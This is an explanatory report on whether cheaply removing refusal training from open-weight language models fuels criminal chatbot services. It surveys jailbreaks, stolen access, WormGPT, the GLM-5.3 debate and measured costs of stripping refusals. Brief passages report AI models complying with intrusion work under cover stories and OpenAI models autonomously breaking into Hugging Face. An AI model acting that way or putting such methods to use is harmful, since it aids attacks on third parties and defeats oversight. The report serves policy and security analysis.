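# Does Cheap Removal of Safety Training Make Criminal AI Services a Mass-Market Threat?

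## Safety training, its removal, and what criminals buy

Large language models (LLMs), the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text and computer code on request. Criminals can use them too, for example to draft fake invoices, so developers train most models to refuse requests for help with crime. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them so that the model stops refusing.

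Since 2023, sellers on hacking forums and messaging apps have offered criminals chatbots that they promise will not refuse requests. Some sellers use models with altered weights, and others do not. How much it matters to this trade that weights are easy to alter depends first on how developers build a model and which stage of that process produces refusals.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training. They feed billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, into a network of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised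 chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but simply continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training rewards the kinds of answer they rate well. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. After it, the model should refuse to write a phishing email (a message that tricks the recipient into handing over a password or a payment).

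A company that runs a chatbot then adds protections outside the model. Filters check prompts and answers for harmful content, staff ban abusive accounts, and some companies check who their customers are. These system-level safeguards work well only while the company controls access. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's app or interface, so every prompt passes through the developer's filters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a private copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as trivial to disable for users who have access to the model itself. When someone runs a private copy to do harm, the model's safety training is the only safeguard left.

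### Why the refusals go and the skills stay

Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, from trillions of words and word fragments, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Later training, on far less data, teaches models when to withhold that knowledge. Removing a model's refusals therefore leaves its knowledge largely intact.

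Studies of these networks' internals fit that account. The research reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) indicates that post-training changes a model's refusal behavior but preserves its knowledge, and that refusal depends on a small part of the network, in one study as few as 5% of its neurons. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think defenders can at best make this burdensome.

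"Uncensored model" is the common trade name for an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed. The name is an overstatement, because removing refusals can only expose what the model learned in training and doesn't make a weak model more capable. If the developer filtered a subject out of the pre-training data, there may be little to expose. Several teams have substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way, though another team's attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective.

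Filtering looks less promising against fraud and hacking. Writing a persuasive email takes the same skill whether the attached invoice is real or fake, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

### Four routes to an unrestricted answer

An offender can get answers that a developer meant to block by using an uncensored model, a jailbreak, a stolen or resold account, or the fine-tuning that some developers of closed models offer customers. Only the uncensored model requires someone outside the developer to have the model's weights.

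An offender can download an uncensored model instead of removing the safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Nobody monitors the prompts, there is no account to ban, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Hosting sites can delete copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. The offender still has to run the model, on their own hardware or on rented machines. The same report says many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. Some open-weight models hardly need modifying. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the competing developer Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past one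 Chinese model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged and works on both closed and open-weight models. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers keep training their models against known jailbreaks, so a prompt that works now may fail a month later, and users of closed models risk a ban with each attempt.

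Offenders still use closed models. Analysts at Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models and easily bypassing their guardrails. The sample includes only hackers who exposed their logs, many of whom used commercial coding assistants, so it may undercount those who run uncensored models in private. It does show that many hackers work without access to model weights.

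**Stolen and resold accounts.** *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the identity-security company Okta, describes a trade in session tokens and API keys, credentials that let a person or program use an AI service without logging in again. Malware steals them from victims' computers, and sellers offer them on criminal forums and messaging platforms. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has studied resellers of discounted access to closed models. Many of these resellers use stolen credentials, because they would lose money buying access at full price and reselling it at a discount.

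A stolen account leaves the model's safety training in place, so the offender will usually still need a jailbreak. The offender benefits because the victim gets the bill and the ban. Much of the demand for irregular access may also have little to do with fraud or hacking. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, which covers mass sign-ups under false identities, describes it as highly probable that users in China were getting around regional restrictions on American models.

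Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. The developer runs the training, so the weights never leave its servers. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have used such fine-tuning interfaces to tamper with a model's safeguards. This method is risky for an offender because the developer can inspect the training examples, monitor how the customer uses the fine-tuned model, and withdraw it.

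If all open-weight models disappeared, or if no one could remove their refusals, offenders would lose the uncensored models but would still have jailbreaks, stolen accounts and whatever fine-tuning interfaces allow.

### What a buyer gets

A criminal LLM service is a chatbot, paid or free, that its operator offers to criminals with the promise that it will not refuse requests. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* distinguishes uncensored models, custom-built criminal models and jailbroken legitimate ones. Buyers can seldom tell which kind they are paying for. Unit 42 examined one service that began advertising in September 2025, at prices from $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access. Its operators would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained their own model. Some services are wrappers, which pass their customers' prompts to another company's model. According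 to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, one 2025 service appeared to be a wrapper around Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Access to a criminal AI service is easy to buy, but the results can be mostly poor. For SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), staff at the security company bought access to one such service through the messaging app Telegram. An automated account handled the conversation, a human operator stepped in to take payment in cryptocurrency, and access followed within about an hour. One request produced a script that anyone could easily find on the web, and another produced ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that hardly worked. The company called the experience "mediocre at best", though it saw some potential for harm and got a functional phishing page out of the service. It also suspects that some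 sites selling under the same name deliver nothing, and cheated customers can hardly complain to the police.

That service takes its name from the original WormGPT, which a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer launched on a hacking forum on 28 June 2023. Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, found licences on sale for 500 to 5,000 euros. SOCRadar gives a lower entry price of about 60 to 100 euros a month, with a private version at several thousand. The programmer told Krebs on Security that roughly 200 customers had paid. He had started from GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware code and phishing templates. He conceded that only the size of his dataset distinguished WormGPT from any other uncensored AI, or even a jailbroken ChatGPT. As press attention grew, he blocked topics such as ransomware and financial crime, while still promising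 forum members malware that antivirus programs would miss. He closed the service on 8 August.

The first famous criminal chatbot was built on GPT-J, a base model that had never gone through safety training, so its maker had no refusals to remove.

### When a service becomes a mass-market threat

A criminal LLM service is a mass-market threat if it meets three conditions: unskilled buyers can use it, ordinary offenders can afford it, and enough of them use it to raise the total harm. A tool that only experts can operate, or that only a few organised groups can afford, may be very dangerous, but it is a different kind of threat. A cheap, simple tool that changes nothing for its users is hardly a threat.

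A buyer with no background in programming needs something that works in a real crime. Removing a model's refusals produces a modified set of weights, which is useless to someone who cannot run it. A service operator can solve that problem with a chat window. The harder problem is that a novice who cannot read code cannot tell ransomware that works from ransomware that hardly does. Unit 42 argues that these tools already extend the power of skilled attackers to "virtually anyone with an internet connection". Its evidence is a set of scripts and messages that its own security researchers obtained and assessed, so it does not show how far a beginner would have got with them.

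The cost of removing safety training is only a small factor in whether offenders can afford a criminal AI service. Someone pays it once per model, and every later user can share the result. Computing costs recur with each prompt, and an operator must also advertise, replace banned accounts and make a profit. WormGPT's removal cost was zero, yet its licences started at 500 euros, according to Krebs on Security. Prices can also collapse for reasons unrelated to model weights. SOCRadar found that the day after WormGPT closed, a seller on the same forums was advertising a replacement for ten dollars. Lin (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found forum users sharing techniques and scripts for building cheap alternatives to the paid services, which limits what any operator can charge. Ordinary offenders may well be able to afford such a service, but a low removal cost is neither necessary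 nor sufficient for that.

The total harm from a criminal AI service depends on how many offenders use it and how much more damage each of them does because of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the concept of marginal risk to open-weight models: the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same comparison works for criminal services. A fraudster who would otherwise have sent the same email from an old template, or written it with a jailbroken commercial chatbot, does no additional harm by subscribing. Cheap removal increases the supply of unrestricted models, but it does not create customers for them or make those customers more successful than they would have been with the alternatives.

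According to the same assessment, small increases in risk from successive releases can still add up to a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable alone. WormGPT, which had about 200 paying customers, ran on a 2021 model, so its record is a poor guide to what a service built on a 2026 model could do.

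## Three views of the threat

In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. Two security firms found in tests that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.3, released in August, was even better at hacking. People who had argued for years about what criminals would do with such a model could now observe it.

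Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a person who has a model's weights can make it stop refusing requests, but they disagree about the consequences. One camp thinks cheap removal of safety training has permanently put abilities close to those of the best models of the day within reach of any offender. Another thinks refusals never held criminals back. A third expects criminals to have these models whatever anyone does, and wants the effort to go into protecting their targets. All three camps write mostly about hacking and much less about fraud, although writing to victims is the most obvious criminal use of a chatbot.

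### Near-frontier ability for any offender

The alarmed view rests on four premises: the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, it is cheap to make them stop refusing harmful requests, nobody monitors what a person does with a private copy, and nobody can take that copy back. If all four hold, any offender will soon be able to use a model as capable as today's best closed ones, with no supervision and no account to lose.

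*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This precaution ended when Z.ai published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have set no end date for their own restrictions, which require an organisation to register before it can use the models that are best at writing exploits (programs or commands that take advantage of a software flaw). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks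 export controls can still reduce the danger, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Anthropic makes the case from its own experience. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely without human help. The company expected other models to catch up, so it gave Mythos only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Five months later Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and no meaningful safeguards. On this account, restricting a model gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities until a competitor openly releases a comparable one.

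Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and the study contrasts GLM-5.3's weak safeguards with the stronger ones on Claude. OpenAI is also a competitor, and its president, Greg Brockman, had published his own warning on 17 August about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills. On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, judged GLM-5.3's abilities similarly, calling it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. This supports the study's claim about the model's abilities but doesn't show how criminals will use them.

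Joshua Saxe, who writes a newsletter on AI and security, thinks the important change is that attackers can now work in private. He makes this argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, an essay he wrote within weeks of GLM-5.2's release. Attackers using closed models could keep opening fake accounts and could talk a model into helping, but the developer logged everything, so an investigator might later read their methods, goals and list of targets. Saxe thinks this risk had helped to keep attackers away from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. GLM-5.2 removed the risk, in his view, because a group could run it on eight high-end chips in a warehouse. He writes that training it to agree to any request "should be trivial".

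He also predicts a criminal trade in access to such models, like the existing trades in malware and stolen passwords. Some operators would host the models and others would build the software that turns a model into a hacking agent. Customers could run several break-ins at once, secretly look for unknown software flaws, or keep up long romance and investment scams with hardly any human effort. This comes closest to predicting a mass market, because buyers would need neither the hardware nor the skill to set up a model themselves.

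Saxe's argument applies even if refusals are easy to get around, because an attacker who can already jailbreak a closed model still benefits from a private copy that no one else is logging. Travis Lanham, founder of the security company Armadin, made the same point to Axios. Roye Bass, an analyst at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers could use GLM-5.2 to build the tools they used to buy from other criminals. If he is right, cheap removal of safety training might take customers away from criminal LLM services, though offenders who can't run a large model themselves would still need someone to run it for them.

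In a later essay, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) says attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. But the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs were relying on closed models, so some attackers will tolerate being recorded. The logs can't show how many others have moved to private copies.

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, bases his view on actual attacks. In December 2026 he said that almost half of the attacks his company tracks are now AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). He also called the current threat landscape the worst of his career. In September he had discussed an incident in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.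 He said the incident wasn't worse because the models were pursuing a limited goal, and that security tools had not stopped them (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*).

Kurtz's evidence is about AI and hacking in general, and it doesn't show that cheap removal of safety training is behind the rise. An attack counts as AI-assisted whether the attacker used a private copy of GLM-5.3 or a chatbot subscription, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, which both articles mention. Kurtz used the September speech to promote frontier AI for defenders, which his company is starting to sell, and Thoelcke observes that the danger appears to be helping the company's results.

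### What criminals are short of

People who hold the second view accept that unrestricted models are easy to get but deny that the lack of one was stopping anybody. Criminals can already get useful answers by jailbreaking commercial models, which are better than the ones they could download. Most offenders lack the skill to use the answers, the machines to run a large model, and a way to turn a break-in or a stolen password into money they can safely spend. Making refusals cheaper to remove solves none of these problems, so it should change crime very little.

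*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, argued at the end of 2025 that criminals keep jailbreaking commercial models instead of building their own for economic reasons. AI companies have already spent billions developing their models, and a criminal operator can exploit the result with clever prompts. Ciancaglini and Sancho acknowledged that anyone can download an uncensored model, but they judged that none was as powerful as a fine-tuned version of Gemini, Google's commercial model. They therefore expected criminals to keep relying on commercial models, and the outcome to depend on how long providers could stay ahead of the jailbreakers.

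Part of that reasoning is now out of date. Ciancaglini and Sancho compare jailbreaking a commercial model with training a new one from scratch, which hardly any criminal would attempt. The realistic alternative is to download a finished model and remove its refusals, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. They dismissed this alternative because the downloadable models weren't good enough, but they wrote before GLM-5.2 existed. By AISI's measure, the best open-weight models are now about as good at hacking as closed models were some months ago. A criminal who was content with a jailbroken commercial model in late 2025 could probably get as much from an open-weight model today.

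Their remarks about demand hold up better. Anthropic had disclosed that a group with suspected links to China used Claude in an espionage campaign, and Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against reading that as a preview of ordinary crime. State-backed groups have money, patience and particular targets, whereas most criminals are opportunistic, have limited resources, and may neither want such a system nor know how to use it.

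They also looked at malware that gets new code from a language model while running on a victim's computer. When the malware uses a commercial model, the provider can disable every copy at once by cancelling the access key. A criminal can avoid this by having the malware download an open-weight model and run it on the victim's machine, as one experimental program did. But each infection then requires a download of more than ten gigabytes, which someone is likely to notice. The model also writes slightly different code every time, and some of it won't work. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that many groups will bother when ordinary malware is more reliable, so an attacker could be better off without a language model even if an unrestricted one were free.

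Trend Micro sells security products and stands to gain when customers are frightened. Its report uses some alarming language, including a claim that the barrier to entry "has collapsed", by which its researchers mean that criminals can rent, hijack or prompt other companies' AI. The researchers' doubts about uncensored models and AI malware don't help the company sell anything, which is some reason to take them seriously.

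Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, a consultancy, made a similar argument after GLM-5.2 came out, accepting the alarmed camp's premise about access but rejecting its conclusion. He told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. But he also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found weren't very good. He thought that among criminals as a whole, the skill needed to use AI on a much larger scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

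### Was Lambert wrong?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, is also a sceptic but argues differently. *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises his earlier objection that a person who downloads a powerful model's weights still lacks the computing power and software that make it effective. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, he looked at what had happened since the release of GLM-5.3. Blanco notes in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the post appeared on 6 October 2026, a week after Anthropic's warning.

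By then the weights had been public for over a month. Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos itself in April. There would have been more security incidents, but he thought this would have sped up a familiar problem rather than caused a leap in risk. He thought the people campaigning against open-weight models had in effect predicted that current models would cripple cyber infrastructure, and he expected events to refute that prediction.

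A month is a short test, because criminals need time to learn a tool and companies often discover a break-in long after it happened. Saxe and Lanham's point about privacy adds another difficulty. If an attacker uses a private copy of GLM-5.3, no developer holds a log that ties the attack to the model, so some harm could occur without anyone being able to attribute it. This doesn't show that the harm happened, but it makes "little public evidence" weaker support for Lambert's view than it first appears.

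Later that month researchers disclosed a run of critical software flaws. The worst were in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, one of them let an attacker take over the server of any site that had not installed the fix. Some people began calling the period "Black October". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that the cyber disaster AI companies had predicted was real but looked different from what people had imagined.

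On 30 October, Lambert revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He "largely" stands by it but is nervous about it, and he notes that he isn't a security expert. He first checked whether anyone had predicted catastrophe. He found that the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be an "actual disaster", and that Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe. He considers both exaggerated. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had predicted "chaos", which Lambert finds more reasonable, although he thinks the chaos had so far reached only companies that run large digital products.

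He is also no longer sure that "fine" describes what he expects, which is that the whole industry will have to make expensive changes to how it works with software. He writes that he should have been more specific and given more credit to the AI safety researchers who had calmly described a new period of instability. Whether "fine" was fair depends on how much trouble the reader already expected. He adds that his underlying view was closer to seeing open models as a source of balance. He still claims that things will speed up without a leap in risk, but he is less confident about how well the world will cope.

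One of Lambert's arguments still holds up well after the events of October. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anybody who opened it in the Firefox browser. Lambert accepts that this could have serious consequences, but he points out that finding the flaw is one step among several and that a criminal would still have to plant such a page. A criminal after money would also have to, for example, find something worth stealing and sell it without getting caught.

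The events of October provide little evidence about open-weight models either way. Mowshowitz recounts that the researchers who found the PHP flaws used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and planned to release a fix before announcing anything, but the news got out about six hours too early. The events did show that AI can find serious flaws faster than website owners can comfortably repair them. Criminals can exploit any site that has not installed the fix, whatever model they use.

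Lambert writes and lectures about open models, and on 22 October he taught a Harvard class called *Open Language Models*. Restrictions on such models would affect the field he has built his reputation in, but he still published his doubts about his own argument.

### Protecting the targets instead

The third camp accepts, as the alarmed camp would, that removing safety training is cheap and that no government can prevent it, since the weights are already on computers all over the world. It adds that even good safeguards can't reliably distinguish a criminal from a legitimate security tester, because both ask for the same things, and that attacks succeed largely because the targets are badly protected. It concludes that a government with limited money and attention should spend them on protecting the targets.

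Tom Uren, who writes a cyber-security newsletter that also runs in the journal *Lawfare*, put this most bluntly in June 2026. He was responding to a joint warning that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, issued by the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that policymakers should prepare for a world in which everybody has a Mythos-level model on a computer on their desk.

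His main evidence is a single hacker. The research group OALABS obtained the hacker's working files from a computer he used to launch attacks. He had used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to help him break into at least 14 companies. He was not an expert, and he was careless enough to edit his CV on the same machine, which revealed his name. Many of his instructions were vague, but the AI still researched exposed systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploit code and collected the data.

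The models hardly resisted, because he presented the work as authorized security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren argues that breaking into a system looks the same from inside a conversation whether or not the user has permission, so a model can't tell the difference without information about the user's intent. He doesn't conclude from this that safeguards are useless.

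The case weakens the claim that criminals' lack of skill protects the public, since a man with little skill got into 14 companies. It also fits the sceptics' claim that criminals do well enough with commercial models, so it gives the alarmed camp no evidence that removing safety training mattered. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally, but OALABS didn't observe this. Elsewhere in the article, he writes more cautiously that attackers can't simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, although expert users can work faster with one. He doesn't report that the hacker made any money.

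Saxe supports this camp's remedy but shares the other camp's diagnosis. He had called GLM-5.2 an emergency, but by 1 July he was writing that "the sky is not falling" and that restriction was a losing battle. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. He also argues that AI has less to add on the attacking side, because a skilled team could already break into any organisation it wanted by traditional methods. He wants defenders to use AI to fix the ordinary failings that let attackers in, such as old software with known flaws, administrators' login pages that anyone can reach, and accounts protected only by a password.

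Saxe and Anthropic disagree less than their tone suggests. Fasano and colleagues grant that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too, and Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a lead. Saxe and Anthropic differ on who should get a powerful model first. Anthropic chose a small group of trusted organisations. Saxe objects that such limits keep the best tools from the people who need them, while attackers get nearly the same abilities from open-weight models.

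Other writers worry about the harms of restricting AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls, limited releases and heavy guardrails could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and political attention away from upgrading vulnerable systems. CyberScoop's opinion article *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) argues that AI companies can find flaws and write fixes, but only the state can build a long-term defence.

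A ban on open-weight models would also hurt legitimate users. An article in *Lawfare* that opposes an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models quotes a company that used one to respond to an attack. The company ran the model on its own machines, which kept sensitive data in-house, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Legitimate use is considerable. In August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), which calls for the United States to build its own. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, but the figure also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately.

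This camp has financial interests as well. Uren's newsletter carries sponsored interviews, and the June issue pointed readers to one about a scheme by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits to make open-source software safer. Saxe sells subscriptions to his newsletter and tells readers that more paid subscriptions would get him to write regularly. Companies that protect targets also get more business if this camp's remedy is adopted, which is why Kurtz can agree with it while sounding like a member of the alarmed camp.

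Uren weakens his own argument in the same June issue when he discusses Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that criminals use to spread malware. The police disrupted a service called Bumblebee in May 2024, but it was back by October. Other services returned within three to six months. Uren still thinks the campaign is worthwhile, because rebuilding takes criminals time and effort and the raids make them distrust one another. He compares it to mowing a lawn. By the same reasoning, delaying criminals' access to powerful models could be worthwhile even though they will get them eventually.

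He could reply that a malware service has servers to seize and operators to arrest, whereas a file of weights has neither once thousands of people hold copies. That seems right, and keeping open-weight models away from criminals may well be "unwinnable". But a criminal LLM service has to advertise, take payments and keep computers running, so police can disrupt it much as they disrupted Bumblebee. Such disruption would matter a good deal if most offenders depend on these services because they can't run a model themselves.

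Protecting targets also works better against hacking than against fraud. A company can close a flaw in PHP by installing a fix, but there is no similar fix for a person who has come to trust a scammer after weeks of affectionate messages. Banks and phone companies can block some payments and messages. The case for concentrating on targets is therefore weaker for scams, and it matters more whether criminals really use unrestricted models and whether the models make them more successful.

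### Where the views part

The three camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, and much of what they disagree about can be measured. Answering five questions would do the most to show which camp is right.

1. **What does it cost to remove a model's safety training?** Everyone assumes that it costs little. If the cost were high, or rose steeply as models grew, the alarmed view would lose a premise and the third camp would lose its reason for giving up on prevention.

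2. **What can the model still do afterwards, and what does it cost to run?** Saxe expects a nearly undamaged frontier agent in a warehouse. Ciancaglini and Sancho found the uncensored models of 2025 inferior to commercial ones. A model that runs only on expensive hardware is also out of reach for most offenders unless someone rents it to them.

3. **What do criminal services sell?** Saxe predicts a trade in private copies of open-weight models. If the services mostly resell jailbroken access to commercial ones, cheap removal has so far had little to do with them.

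4. **How many people use these services, and how much harm do they do with them?** Lambert's argument depends on the harm staying modest, and Kurtz's on its being large already. Neither a count of AI-assisted attacks nor a quiet month after a release can settle this, since the useful comparison is with what the same offenders would have done otherwise.

5. **What do the safeguards on commercial models still achieve?** If they stop or expose many offenders, an unrestricted alternative gives those offenders a way out, and cheap removal matters a great deal. If most offenders get past them as easily as the hacker in the OALABS case, an uncensored model offers them mainly privacy.

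## What removing safety training costs

Published attempts to remove a model's refusals have cost between nothing and about $4,400. The cheapest involved small or old models, and the most expensive involved GLM-5.3, which came close to the best closed models in some hacking tests. A small criminal business could afford even $4,400, so those who warn that removal is cheap are right. The figures are hard to compare, though, because some researchers counted only the final run on a rented chip, while others included preparation.

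Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, which are its individual weights. They measure the work of removing its safety training in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. To test the result, they send the model the same harmful requests before and after the removal and compare how many it refuses.

### The Llama experiments

In 2023 the most capable open-weight model was Meta's Llama 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. Meta had invested heavily in safety training for the chat version. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing nearly all of the chat model's refusals with one chip and less than $200, including the cost of the training examples. Of 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the modified one refused five (0.6%).

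Lermen and colleagues had produced those questions with help from another AI model, and they covered the same kinds of misuse as the training examples. A test that resembles the training tends to overstate how well the training worked. But the modified model also refused only about a dozen of 103 questions on copyright, which the training had not covered, and only five of 520 harmful instructions written by other researchers.

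The unmodified Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of the 520 instructions when a simple jailbreak was used. So in 2023, changing the weights got far more answers than that jailbreak did.

In July 2024, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) described removing the safety training from Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. For the version with 8 billion parameters, this took five minutes on one chip and cost less than 50 cents. For the 70-billion version, it took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer techniques cut the times to one minute for the smaller version and 30 minutes for the larger. The smaller version took half an hour on a free cloud service with a weaker chip.

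According to Volkov, removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, thanks to better algorithms. In the first Badllama study, removal took tens of hours for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. By 2024, it took less than an hour for a model five times as large.

Computing became far cheaper, but the drop from $200 to $2.50 exaggerates the change because the two figures cover different expenses. Lermen and colleagues' budget covered making the training examples as well as renting the chip, whereas Volkov reused examples from the earlier Badllama studies and counted only the chip.

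Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025. The price is already down to a few dollars, so a further fall in the skill required probably matters more. According to the law firm Akerman, a *Financial Times* journalist removed the refusals of Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, in under ten minutes with no specialist hardware. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that software can now do the work automatically in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. A laptop like that can hold only a small model, so his remark doesn't apply to models near the frontier.

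### The bill for GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion parameters, according to Blanco, nearly eleven times as many as the largest Llama models in those experiments. Fasano and colleagues removed its refusals as part of Anthropic's study. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites their figures of about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, for the work. The modified model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%. A footnote in the study gives an estimate of about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200, for a team experienced in such work.

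Both sums work out at $2 per GPU-hour. On a machine with eight chips, 2,200 GPU-hours would take eleven or twelve days and 600 would take about three. Vonk reports that outsiders' modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Z.ai said it had also used its two-week delay to harden the model, but that didn't hold up the people modifying it for long.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one of these modified versions, which its uploader claims refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader ran the tests, but the figure falls within Anthropic's range of 2% to 12%, which suggests that Anthropic's result didn't depend on a leading lab's resources.

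Fasano and colleagues also asked GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in a simulated world, trying each approach 50 times per variant. The model complied in 64% of attempts when they gave it a cover story, and in 92% when they used another trick that needs more control than Claude's developer interface allows. Neither approach changed the weights. After they removed the model's refusals, it complied every time. For someone with a private copy, spending $4,400 on computing to remove refusals therefore raised the compliance rate by eight percentage points over the second trick, which is free.

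An offender might still want those eight points, because a refusal could interrupt a long task and an uncensored model doesn't require disguising each request. But GLM-5.3 complied with most of the requests in this test even with its safety training intact. When a model's refusals are this weak, the cost of removing them matters less than people in the debate suggest.

The measured costs, by date, are:

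| Experiment | Model and parameters | Computing | Cost | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | One chip | Under $200, including training examples | From 95% to 0.6% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 5 minutes on one chip | Under $0.50 | Significantly fewer |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 minutes on one chip | Under $2.50 | Significantly fewer |
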